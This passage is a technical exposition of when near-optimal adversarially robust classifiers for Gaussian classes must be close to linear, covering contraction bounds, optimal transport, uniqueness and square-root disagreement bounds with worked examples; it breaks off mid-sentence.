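# When near-optimal robust classifiers must be close to linear, and when robustness needs a nonlinear rule

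## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "benign" or "malignant" to a list of measurements. In adversarial classification, an attacker may alter the input within stated limits before the classifier receives it, and a robust classifier still gives the right label. The subject grew quickly in the 2010s, after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

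Anyone building a robust classifier has to choose what kind of function to fit. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with a threshold. It is easy to fit and inspect, and one can calculate exactly how much damage an attacker can do to it. A deep neural network can draw boundaries of almost any shape, but it needs much more data and computing. This choice raises two questions for given data and a given attacker. Is a linear rule good enough? And will a network that turns out nearly as robust as possible have learned something close to a linear rule? If both answers are yes, the network has no advantage over the linear rule.

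### Rules, attackers and risks

A classifier, also called a rule here, splits the space of inputs into two decision regions, S₊ and S₋, one for each of the labels +1 and −1. The decision regions of a linear rule are half-spaces, each consisting of all the points on one side of a flat boundary. In one dimension, a half-space is a half-line.

The perturbation set lists the changes an attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes specifying this set the first step, because a claim of robustness is meaningful only if we know which attacks it covers. The set usually contains all vectors whose norm, or length, is at most some radius ε. The same ε can allow much larger changes under one norm than under another. Under the maximum norm with ε = 0.01, an attacker may shift each of an image's 10,000 pixels by 0.01, for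 a total change of Euclidean length 1. Under the Euclidean norm with the same ε, the total change may have length at most 0.01. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) allows any set that is closed, convex, symmetric about the origin and extends some distance from the origin in every direction.

The standard risk of a rule is the probability that it mislabels an unaltered input, and the Bayes rule is the rule that minimizes this risk. The robust risk is the probability that some allowed change makes the rule mislabel the input. This definition assumes an attacker who knows both the rule and the true label and always finds the most damaging change. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so the robust risk is never below the standard risk.

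In a simple example, a single measurement x follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes. Its mean is −2 in class −1 and +2 in class +1. The rule "answer +1 when x is above 0" has a standard risk of 2.3%, the probability that an input falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean towards the other class. If an attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5, the rule classifies an input from class +1 correctly under every attack only if x is above 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the class mean. The same holds in mirror image for class −1, so the robust risk is 6.7%. No rule, linear or not, has a lower robust risk, because an attacker can push every input 0.5 towards the other class. This leaves two normal distributions with means −1.5 and +1.5, which no rule can distinguish with an error rate below 6.7%.

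In general, write π for the share of class +1, and P₊ and P₋ for the distributions of the two classes. The enlargement of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. Then

robust risk = π · P₊(enlargement of S₋) + (1 − π) · P₋(enlargement of S₊).

With ε = 0 the enlargements disappear and the formula gives the standard risk.

### Why the best label at each point can be the wrong choice

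Minimising the standard risk is easy in principle. The best rule picks the more likely of the two classes at each point, because the choice at one point does not affect the best choice at any other.

Enlargement removes this independence. If the classifier in the example above keeps its threshold at 0 but labels the single input x = 1 as −1, its standard risk doesn't change, because a single point has probability zero. But the attacker can move every input between 0.5 and 1.5 to that point. That interval contains 24% of class +1, so the robust risk rises from 6.7% to 18.8%.

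Giving a region its correct label can also increase robust risk, as an example in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows. Inputs lie between −1 and 1. Those within 1/4 of zero all belong to class −1 and have density 1/5. The rest all belong to class +1 and have density 3/5. The Bayes rule labels the middle interval −1 and makes no errors when there is no attack. Against an attacker with ε = 0.2, it fails on 32% of inputs, of which 24% are class +1 inputs near the two borders and 8% are class −1 inputs near them. A rule that always predicts +1 misclassifies all of class −1, which is only 10% of the data, and the attacker can't cause any more errors. Its robust risk is therefore 10%, which Frank proves is the minimum. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) found the same effect with three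 Gaussian classes in a row, where the more robust rule may never predict the middle class.

So finding the best robust rule requires comparing whole regions, rather than looking at densities point by point. It is not obvious that this rule should have a simple shape, even for two Gaussian classes whose Bayes rule is linear.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The optimal robust classifier is linear" can mean any of the following.

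1. *A best rule is linear.* Among the rules with the smallest robust risk, at least one is linear.
2. *Every best rule is linear.* No nonlinear rule ties with it.
3. *Every nearly best rule is close to linear.* A rule whose robust risk is only slightly above the minimum can differ only slightly from some half-space.

The first claim is enough for someone who only wants a good rule. Bhagoji and colleagues proved it for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Dobriban and colleagues proved it for classes of unequal size with the same spread in every direction, against an attacker who can move each input a limited Euclidean distance. Both results give a formula for the rule.

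The second claim needs a separate argument, because Frank's example with the middle stretch satisfies the first claim and violates the second. The rule that always answers +1 has a robust risk of exactly 10% there, and it counts as linear because it is a threshold far to the left of all the data. The risk stays the same if the rule is changed to answer −1 on any subset of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For two equally common Gaussian classes of equal variance on a line, Frank shows that the midpoint threshold is the only optimal rule, apart from the label of the boundary point, as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. In the running example, that means any ε below 2. At ε = 2 the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, and always answering +1, or always −1, does as well as the threshold.

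Even when every best rule is linear, there may be more than one best rule. Frank gives an example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the chance of label +1 is 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. For any ε up to 1/3, all thresholds between −ε and ε tie for the lowest robust risk. With ε = 0.2, the thresholds −0.2 and 0.2 both have a robust risk of 40%, although they disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Their standard risk is 30%, while the threshold at 0 has a standard risk of 25%, so it is the better choice.

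Ties also matter for training. Practical methods minimise a convex loss, which is a smoother substitute for the error count. According to Frank, the follow-up paper *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, driving such a loss to its minimum under attack is guaranteed to minimise the robust risk exactly when the best robust rule is unique, apart from harmless differences of the kind just described. When uniqueness holds in general is an open problem.

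Only the third claim applies to trained networks, since none of them is exactly optimal. It is also the hardest to prove. Proving it requires an upper bound on how much a rule can differ from a half-space, given how far its robust risk exceeds the minimum. This bound must shrink to zero as the excess risk does.

### What "close" and "nearly best" have to mean

Two rules are close if the set on which they disagree, called their symmetric difference, has small probability. We measure closeness by probability because changing a rule where data are rare barely changes its risk. Suppose that in the running example a rule has its threshold at 0 but assigns the label −1 again for every x above 5. Its decision region for −1 has two separate, infinitely long pieces, so its shape is very different from a single half-line. But it disagrees with the threshold rule on only 0.07% of inputs, and its robust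 risk is 7.0% instead of 6.7%. A theorem stating that every near-optimal rule has a decision region shaped like a half-line would therefore be false.

The converse is false. The rule that mislabels the single point x = 1 disagrees with the best rule on a set of probability zero, but its robust risk is nearly three times as high. A network that agrees with the best linear rule on 99.9% of test inputs may therefore still be far from robust.

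"Nearly best" needs a baseline, and the literature uses several. The smallest robust risk that any rule can reach, linear or not, fits the question best. A rule's excess robust risk, written η, is its robust risk minus that minimum. Kumano (2026) measures error this way in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. Dobriban and colleagues, in the one published theorem that says nearly best rules are close to linear, instead use the smallest *standard* risk. In the running example that is 2.3%, and even the rule with the smallest robust risk is 4.4 percentage points above it, so a bound based on that gap cannot shrink to zero. A third baseline is the smallest robust risk among linear rules, which Dohmatob used in 2024, according to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It suits the study of how to fit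 linear rules but is useless for deciding whether to use one, because it assumes the rule is linear.

### Why opinion was divided

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If an attacker shifts each of n coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, a weighted sum with weights of average magnitude m changes by εmn. In high dimension, many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one. In one of their experiments, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when each pixel could move by a quarter of its range. They saw a "fundamental tension" between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models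 that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. They pointed out that deep networks can at least represent a function that is constant around each training point but changes between training points.

Mądry and colleagues strengthened the expectation that robustness needs a nonlinear boundary. They drew a set of points that a straight line separates, then drew a square around each point to show how far an attacker could move it. The line cut through some of the squares, and only a much more crooked boundary avoided them all. Their experiments on handwritten digits seemed to support this. Small networks that could learn the task under ordinary training predicted one class for every input when trained against attacks, while larger ones still learned the task.

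When Tanay and Griffin (2016) reviewed the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, it was "currently generally accepted", but they did not think it sufficient. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), they attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries tilted so that they lie close to the data. Later measurements were hard to reconcile with either explanation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly in image networks. Training against attacks made the boundaries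 flatter and moved them further from the images, and vulnerability correlated with curvature.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking about a type of classifier when the answer depends on the data and the attacker. A linear rule can lose accuracy under attack even when no other rule would do better. In the running example, the attack nearly triples the error of the threshold rule, but no curved rule has a lower error under attack. In Mądry and colleagues' drawing, by contrast, the classes do not overlap, and a rule with no robust errors exists but must be nonlinear. Paiton and colleagues measured how flat the boundaries are near a few dozen test images, and flatness there is a much weaker property than closeness to one half-space over the whole distribution.

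### The order of checks

For a particular problem it makes sense to proceed as follows.

1. Write down the perturbation set. An attacker who nudges every coordinate a little is a different opponent from one who overwrites three coordinates completely, and the second can make a linear rule a poor choice even for Gaussian data.
2. Look at the classes. If there are two, each a single Gaussian cloud and both of the same shape, and the attacker's changes are bounded in norm, then a linear rule is best. Compute it, together with its robust risk.
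3. Subtract that minimum from the robust risk of any other candidate to get η, and bound how far a rule with that η can stray from a half-space.
4. If the classes do not fit the description, find out where they depart from it. The two clouds may differ in shape, the useful signal may not be a weighted sum of the inputs, a class may have several clusters, or there may be a third class. Each calls for a different nonlinear rule.
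5. Fit the rule to data and test it under attack. A simulated attack can miss changes that would have worked, so on the test inputs it gives only a lower limit on the robust error; an upper limit takes a proof.

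## Finding the best robust rule for two Gaussian classes

When both classes are single Gaussian clouds of the same shape, a short calculation gives the best robust rule. An optimal attack against that rule shifts every input in a class by the same amount in the same direction. The problem under attack then reduces to an ordinary classification problem with the two means closer together, called the contracted problem. Its solution is a half-space given by Fisher's linear discriminant.

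Let class +1 follow N(μ, Σ) and class −1 follow N(−μ, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This loses no generality, because subtracting the midpoint of any two means m₊ and m₋ from every input puts them at ±μ, with μ = (m₊ − m₋)/2. As before, π is the share of class +1. The class imbalance is q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero when the classes are equally common and positive when class +1 is rarer. The perturbation set is closed, convex and symmetric about zero, like the ball of any norm.

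A shift of a given length matters more along a low-variance feature than along a noisy one. The natural length of a vector v is therefore √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures length in standard deviations. If Σ is the identity matrix I, this is the ordinary Euclidean length.

### The procedure

1. Among all allowed changes, find the z that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). An attacker who subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1 brings the means as close together as any allowed constant shift can.
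2. Solve the contracted problem, with means ±(μ − z). Its Bayes rule has weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and answers +1 when wᵀx is above q/2.
3. Certify the answer. Let r be the square root of the minimum found in step 1, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The smallest robust risk that any rule can reach is

π · Φ(q/(2r) − r) + (1 − π) · Φ(−q/(2r) − r).

When the classes are equally common, this is Φ(−r). In the running example, r = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives the 6.7% found earlier. Step 1 is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly even with many features.

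### Why no rule does better

Take any rule, linear or not. One option open to the attacker is to subtract z from every input of class +1 and add z to every input of class −1. Both moves are legal because the perturbation set is symmetric. The shifted inputs follow N(μ − z, Σ) and N(−(μ − z), Σ), so under this attack the rule errs exactly as often as it would on unaltered inputs from the contracted problem. Since this is only one possible attack, the robust risk cannot be smaller than that:

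robust risk of a rule ≥ standard risk of the same rule in the contracted problem.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, proved this contraction lower bound for equally common classes, but the argument works for any class proportions and any allowed shift. It uses neither convexity nor the Gaussian shape.

We use the Gaussian assumption to solve the contracted problem. Because both classes have the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms cancel in the logarithm of their density ratio, leaving 2wᵀx. The more likely label is +1 exactly when 2wᵀx exceeds q, which gives the half-space of step 2. In class +1 of the contracted problem, wᵀx has mean r² and standard deviation r, so it falls below q/2 with probability Φ(q/(2r) − r). The same calculation for class −1 gives the other half of the formula.

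We still need to show that this half-space has the same risk under attack in the original problem as it has without an attack in the contracted one. An attack affects a linear rule only by changing wᵀx. For an input of class +1, the attacker lowers wᵀx by the maximum of wᵀδ over all allowed changes δ, and for class −1 the attacker raises it by the same amount. If this maximum is wᵀz, then the constant shift is the worst attack on every input, and the two risks are equal.

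Because the set of allowed changes is convex, wᵀz equals the largest value of wᵀδ over all allowed changes δ. For any such δ, every point on the segment from z to δ is also allowed. Moving a small fraction t of the way from z to δ changes the squared distance in step 1 by −2t · wᵀ(δ − z), plus a term of order t². Since z gives the smallest distance, the squared distance cannot decrease, so wᵀδ ≤ wᵀz. Dan and colleagues reach the same equality by treating the problem as a game. The attacker picks z to make wᵀ(μ − z) small, and the defender picks w, subject to wᵀΣw ≤ 1, to make it large. Convexity lets them apply von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the order of the moves does not matter.

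If the set of allowed attacks is not convex, the lower bound on robust error can be smaller than the error of the best linear rule. Suppose the classes are equally common with μ = (1, 1) and Σ = I, and the attacker may change either feature by up to 0.5 but not both. The best constant shift changes one feature by 0.5 and gives a lower bound of 13.2%. Against a linear rule, the attacker always changes the feature with the larger weight, and no linear rule gets below 14.4%. A nonlinear rule might do better, since the contraction bound only rules out errors below 13.2%.

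The two halves of the proof also protect against numerical error. A solver returns only an approximate z, but any allowed z gives a valid lower bound when one puts its distance into the formula of step 3. Any linear rule gives an upper bound, because its robust risk has an exact formula. Write h(w) for the largest value of wᵀδ and s for √(wᵀΣw). The rule that answers +1 when wᵀx is above c has robust risk

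π · Φ((c + h(w) − wᵀμ)/s) + (1 − π) · Φ((h(w) − c − wᵀμ)/s).

For a Euclidean attacker, h(w) is ε times the length of w, and for an attacker bounded in the maximum norm, it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the upper and lower bounds agree to three decimals, they give the minimum to that precision, regardless of how the solver found z and w.

The bound also applies to rules that are not optimal. The smallest robust risk equals the smallest standard risk in the contracted problem, so subtracting it from both sides gives

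η ≥ excess standard risk of the same rule in the contracted problem.

A rule with η = 0 must therefore be a Bayes rule of the contracted problem. In that problem, the two labels are equally likely only on the hyperplane wᵀx = q/2, which has probability zero. So if μ lies outside the perturbation set, every best robust rule matches the half-space of step 2 except on a set of inputs of probability zero.

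### Two published routes

Bhagoji and colleagues derived the result using optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. If the attacker can move an input from each class to the same point, any rule gives that point a single label and so gets one of the two inputs wrong. They matched the inputs of one class with those of the other so that the attacker can merge as many pairs as possible in this way. When the classes are equally common, every rule has a robust risk of at least half the share of pairs that the attacker can merge. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, this bound equals the smallest possible robust risk for any two distributions, so the method also yields bounds for image data.

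For Gaussian classes, the best matching shifts the two classes towards each other by z and pairs the inputs that land on the same point. In the running example, the shifted bell curves are centred at −1.5 and +1.5 and share 13.4% of their area. The inputs in each pair are 1 apart, such as 0.5 from class +1 and −0.5 from class −1, which the attacker can both move to 0. Half of 13.4% is 6.7%, the robust risk of the threshold at 0. In general, convex duality gives a linear rule whose robust risk equals the bound from the matching. Dan and colleagues restated this theorem in the form of steps 1 and 2 and proved it without transport theory, again for equally common classes.

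Dobriban and colleagues use a different argument that allows unequal classes but requires Σ = I and a Euclidean attacker with ε below the length of μ. They start from an arbitrary rule with regions S₋ and S₊ and replace each region with a half-space perpendicular to μ. The replacement for S₋ has the same probability under class +1 as S₋ did. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged among all sets of equal probability, so the attacker can push no more of class +1 into the wrong region than before. The same reasoning applies to S₊, whose replacement has the same probability under class −1 as S₊ did.

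The two half-spaces come from separate constructions, but they leave no gap of unlabeled inputs between them. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about testing one hypothesis against another. It implies that among all sets with a given probability under class +1, the half-space on the side of class −1 has the highest probability under class −1. Under class −1, the replacement for S₋ is therefore at least as probable as S₋, and the replacement for S₊ is exactly as probable as S₊. These probabilities sum to at least 1, so the half-spaces meet or overlap. Trimming any overlap gives the two regions of a linear rule and can only reduce the errors.

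Unlike the contraction bound, this argument shows that for every rule there is a linear rule with weights μ whose standard risk and robust risk are *both* no higher. The construction does not depend on ε, so the same linear rule is at least as good for every ε below the length of μ. Someone who does not know the attacker's strength can therefore restrict the search to thresholds along μ.

The isoperimetric argument depends on both the attack and the data being round. Dobriban and colleagues extend it to other covariance matrices only when μ lies along the directions where the variance takes its smallest value, λ. The contraction argument needs no such condition. It also shows that the threshold in their formula for that case should contain λ where they print √λ.

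| Result | Class shares | Common covariance | Attacker | Best among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues; Dan and colleagues | equal | any | any closed, convex, symmetric set | all rules |
| Dobriban and colleagues, main theorem | any | same spread in every direction | Euclidean | all rules |
| Dobriban and colleagues, second theorem | any | same spread in every direction | maximum norm | linear rules |
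| Contraction argument with weights π and 1 − π | any | any | any closed, convex, symmetric set | all rules |

None of the three papers states the last row as a theorem, but it follows from the proof above. Dobriban and colleagues do use the contraction argument with unequal shares in a three-class problem, and they credit the argument to Dan and colleagues.

### Unequal classes

With Σ = I and a Euclidean attacker, the best shift points along μ and has length ε, so the weights keep their direction and only the threshold can move. Measured along μ, the threshold is q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the threshold stays at 0 for any attacker strength, so the Bayes rule is also the best robust rule. If they are not, the threshold moves towards the mean of the rarer class as ε grows, and eventually past it.

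Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of the data, and ε = 0.5. Here q = ln 4, and the threshold doubles.

| Rule | Threshold | Standard risk | Robust risk | Positives missed under attack | Negatives mislabelled under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 58% | 12% |
| Best robust rule | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 81% | 3% |
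| Always "negative" | none | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes rule does worse than a rule that ignores the input, because its threshold of 0.69 is too low. A small change in this threshold affects positives near 1.19, which the attacker can just push below it, and negatives near 0.19, which the attacker can just push above it. Weighted by class share, these negatives are exactly twice as dense as these positives, so raising the threshold slightly prevents two errors on negatives for each new error on positives. Raising it further keeps reducing the total error under attack until the threshold reaches 1.39, where the two densities are equal.

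The best robust rule may not be suitable for deployment. Here it misses 65% of positives without an attack and 81% under attack. Because positives are rare and robust risk counts all errors equally, the best rule labels fewer points positive as the attacker gets stronger. At ε = 0.9 the threshold reaches 6.9, almost six standard deviations above the mean of the positives, and the rule hardly ever predicts "positive". If missed positives are worse than false alarms, they should get more weight. Weighting replaces π and 1 − π with each class's share times the weight of an error on that class, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

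If the attacker appears only some of the time, the best threshold lies between the one that minimizes standard risk and the one that minimizes robust risk. For example, if an attack with ε = 0.5 happens half the time, the average of the two risks is lowest at a threshold of about 0.98. By the result on simultaneous improvement, no nonlinear rule has a lower average.

Adding random noise to the training data, a common heuristic for robustness, reproduces the best robust rule in this setting if the noise has variance ε/(‖μ‖ − ε), which is 1 in the example. Dobriban and colleagues give a different formula, which matches the signal-to-noise ratio of the contracted problem. The difference doesn't matter when the classes are equally common, because noise then leaves the threshold at 0. In the example, however, their formula gives a variance of 3, which moves the threshold to 2.77 and results in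 a robust risk of 19.8%, hardly better than always answering "negative".

### When the attack has a different shape from the data

Minimizing standard risk and minimizing robust risk can also require different rules when the classes are equally common. Bhagoji and colleagues note that a single rule is best for all ε if the perturbation set has the same shape as the contours of the Gaussian density, because the best shift is then proportional to μ. For other perturbation sets, the weights themselves generally change with ε.

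Consider a Euclidean attacker and a general Σ. For wᵀz to be as large as possible, z must point along w and have length ε. Substituting this into w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) gives

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, where κ solves κ‖w‖ = ε.

This is the ordinary discriminant with a constant added to every variance, a correction statisticians call ridge regularisation. Suppose the first of two independent features has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The Bayes rule gives the second feature 30 times the weight of the first and errs on fewer than 0.1% of unaltered inputs. But an attacker with ε = 0.3 can cancel the difference in means on the second feature, and the Bayes rule's robust risk is 38%. In the best robust rule, the added constant κ is about 0.13 and the second feature has only 2.5 times the weight of the first. This lowers the robust risk to 18% but raises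 the standard risk to about 5%.

An attacker bounded in the maximum norm may change every feature by up to ε. If Σ = I, step 1 splits into a separate problem for each feature, and the attacker moves each mean as far towards zero as ε allows. The weights of the best rule are then

- μᵢ − ε if μᵢ is above ε,
- μᵢ + ε if μᵢ is below −ε,
- 0 if μᵢ lies between −ε and ε.

This operation is called soft-thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues proved that these weights, with the threshold q/2, are optimal among linear rules for classes of any size. The contraction lower bound extends the result to all rules.

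The best robust rule gives no weight to weak features, those whose mean μᵢ is smaller than ε, even if there are many of them. A feature with weight wᵢ adds wᵢμᵢ to the separation between the classes, but the attacker can remove ε|wᵢ|, so any weight on a weak feature reduces the separation.

For example, let one feature have mean 2 and another hundred have mean 0.2 each, with equally common classes. The hundred weak features together carry as much information as the strong one, and the Bayes rule uses all 101 features to reach a standard risk of 0.2%. With ε = 0.25, its robust risk is 18.8%. The best robust rule uses only the strong feature, which raises the standard risk to 2.3% but lowers the robust risk to 4.0%.

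If the features are independent but differ in variance, each feature's weight is its soft-thresholded mean divided by its variance. A feature whose mean is below ε gets no weight, however small its variance. Correlated features have no such closed formula, but a feature still gets no weight whenever the best shift z moves it by less than the full ε.

### When the attack is as large as the signal

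If the perturbation set contains μ, the best shift is z = μ, and both classes of the contracted problem have mean zero. The classes are then identical, as in the running example at ε = 2, so the smallest robust risk is the share of the rarer class, which is achieved by always predicting the more common class. The perturbation set contains μ once ε reaches the length of μ for a Euclidean attacker, or the largest |μᵢ| for an attacker bounded in the maximum norm.

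Two problems that are equally easy without an attacker can therefore differ greatly in difficulty with one. Dan and colleagues compare two cases with d features, Σ = I and equally common classes. In the first, each feature has mean 6/√d. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. The vector μ has length 6 in both cases, and the Bayes rule errs on about one input in a billion. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 6/√d, which is only 0.06 standard deviations when there are 10,000 features. The smallest robust risk rises to 50% in the first case, no better than guessing, but stays near one in a billion in the second. Dan and colleagues propose 2r as a measure of difficulty under attack and call it the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio.

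Beyond this point, the threshold between the means does worse than a constant answer. In the running example with ε = 3, the threshold at 0 has a robust risk of 84%, against 50% for a constant answer. An adversarial training run that ends in a constant answer has therefore not necessarily failed, because a constant answer is the best possible rule when μ lies within the attacker's reach.

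## Bounding how far a nearly best rule can be from the best half-space

The contraction bound applies to every rule, so it limits how much a nearly best rule can differ from the best half-space. A rule with excess robust risk η has excess standard risk of at most η in the contracted problem. In that problem, disagreeing with the best half-space anywhere off its boundary adds errors, so a rule with small η can disagree with it only on a small share of inputs.

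### The inequality

Let g₊ and g₋ be the densities of the two classes in the contracted problem, N(μ − z, Σ) and N(−(μ − z), Σ). Let D be the set of inputs on which some rule disagrees with the best half-space. The half-space gives each point its more likely label, so the rule gives each point of D the less likely one. The extra errors at x are the difference between π·g₊(x) and (1 − π)·g₋(x), and adding them up over D gives the rule's excess standard risk. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* starts from the same identity. Together with the contraction bound, it gives

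η ≥ ∫ |π·g₊(x) − (1 − π)·g₋(x)| dx, where the integral runs over D.

This holds in any number of dimensions, for any class shares and for any closed, convex, symmetric perturbation set. The rule's regions may have any shape and any number of pieces, as long as they have well-defined probabilities.

Dan and colleagues used the first half of the argument, the contraction bound, to show how much training data any method needs. Cai and Zhang (2018), in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis*, proved a version of the second half for Gaussian classes without an attacker. Neither paper combines the two halves. The one published theorem on nearly best robust rules uses isoperimetry instead.

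### Numbers for equally common classes

Let t = wᵀx/r, the signed distance of an input from the best boundary in standard deviations. In the contracted problem, t follows N(r, 1) in class +1 and N(−r, 1) in class −1. Among inputs at a given t, the shares of the two labels differ by tanh(r|t|). In the running example, r = 1.5, so the labels split 57 to 43 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary. Switching the answer there adds 15 errors per hundred inputs, compared with 91 at a distance of 1.

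The cheapest way to disagree on a given share of inputs is therefore to switch the labels in a band around the boundary, where |t| is at most some a. Integrating over the band gives an exact bound. Solve

η = Φ(a − r) − Φ(a + r) + 2Φ(r) − 1

for a. The probability of disagreement is then at most Φ(a + r) + Φ(a − r) − 1. For small η this is approximately

2√(φ(r)·η/r),

where φ is the standard normal density. The table gives the exact values.

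| r | Smallest robust risk | Largest disagreement at η = 0.1 points | Largest disagreement at η = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 12.6% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The short formula is accurate when η is small compared with the smallest robust risk, but at r = 3 and η = 1 point it gives 0.8% instead of 1.3%. Cai and Zhang state the same formula the other way round, as a lower bound on the excess risk given the disagreement. Their constant is right only in the limit of small disagreement. At r = 1.5, disagreement on a band containing 5.9% of inputs adds 1.00 points of excess risk, slightly less than their lower bound of 1.02.

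If the classes are not equally common, φ(r) in the short formula becomes 2√(π(1 − π)) · φ(r) · exp(−q²/(8r²)), the total density at the boundary. In the earlier example with 20% positives and ε = 0.5, always answering "negative" has an η of 1.4 points. The bound allows about 11% disagreement with the best half-space, and the actual disagreement is 6%. So a rule can be close to the best half-space and still never detect a positive, because the best half-space rarely answers "positive" either.

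The bound also gives a lower limit on a rule's robust risk from how often it disagrees with the best half-space. Suppose we shift each test input by z towards the other class and find that a network disagrees with the best half-space on 10% of the shifted inputs. With r = 1.5, we can conclude that its robust risk is at least 2.7 points above the minimum, without searching for adversarial examples. Using η to show that a rule is close to the best half-space is much harder in practice. To guarantee less than 1% disagreement at r = 1.5, η must be below 0.03 points, and measuring a robust risk that precisely takes several hundred thousand test inputs. Someone who already has both rules would do better to count how often they disagree.

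### Why the square root is unavoidable

In the running example, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.32 raises the robust risk from 6.7% to 7.7%. The old and new rules disagree on 4.2% of inputs in the contracted problem, where the bound allows up to 5.9%. The robust risk is flat at its minimum, so moving the threshold by a small amount s adds excess risk proportional to s², while the disagreement grows in proportion to s. For small η, the shifted threshold disagrees on about √(2φ(r)·η/r) of inputs. This is 71% of the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened by more than a factor of √2.

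The square root comes from how often the two labels nearly tie. A general lemma in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) shows that, for standard risk under the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits the probability of near ties, the disagreement with the Bayes rule is at most a constant times a power of the excess risk. The power is 1/2 for two Gaussian classes, because the probability that the label shares differ by less than u is proportional to u when u is small. If near ties never occurred, the disagreement would be at most proportional to the excess risk.

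### When the best rule stops being unique

The bound weakens as r shrinks and gives no guarantee at r = 0, where the attacker can make the classes identical. If ε = 1.9 in the running example, then r = 0.1, and the threshold at 0 has a robust risk of 46%. The rule that always answers +1 has a robust risk of 50%, only four percentage points higher, although it disagrees with the threshold on half of all inputs. At ε = 2 the two rules tie, so no theorem could show that every nearly best rule is close to the threshold.

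Uniqueness also ends here. Without an attacker, two rules count as the same if they disagree with probability zero. That convention fails under attack, since relabelling a single point can raise the robust risk. Frank therefore calls two best rules equivalent up to degeneracy if every rule between them is also best, where a rule lies between them if it matches both wherever they agree. The best rule is unique up to degeneracy if all best rules are equivalent in this sense.

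Two of Frank's examples from earlier show the difference. When class −1 occupies only a middle stretch and ε = 0.2, all relabellings of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 are equivalent, because any labels there give the same robust risk. In the example with a step in the label probabilities, the tied thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 are not equivalent, because a rule whose labels alternate in the interval between them would let the attacker exploit many more inputs.

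Frank shows by elimination that two Gaussian classes like those in the running example have a unique best rule exactly when ε is below half the distance between the means. At a boundary point of a best rule, the density of one class at distance ε on one side must equal the density of the other class at distance ε on the other side. Only the midpoint between the means satisfies this condition. A threshold there with its labels reversed fails the second-order test for a minimum. The remaining candidates are the midpoint threshold and the two constant rules, and the threshold has the lowest robust risk until ε reaches half the distance between the means.

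Frank also gives a criterion for uniqueness in any dimension. If the data have a density, the best rule is unique exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs at which the two labels are equally likely (ties) have probability zero. For Gaussian classes with μ outside the perturbation set, the ties under the constant shift lie on a hyperplane, which has probability zero, so the best half-space is unique in this sense too. The criterion concerns exact ties, while the inequality for η also accounts for near ties, so it covers rules that are not quite optimal.

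*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) also uses the probability of near ties under an optimal attack, in this case to bound η by the excess training loss. For Gaussian classes on a line with means at most √2 standard deviations apart, the estimate of that probability has the distance between the means minus 2ε in its denominator. So as the attacker approaches the critical strength, a small excess training loss gives a weaker bound on η, and a small η gives a weaker bound on the rule's distance from the best half-space.

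### From shifted inputs to real ones

So far, all probabilities of disagreement have referred to the contracted problem, in which the attacker has already shifted every input. To convert them, let s = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) be the length of the shift in standard deviations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a set with probability p in the contracted problem has probability at most

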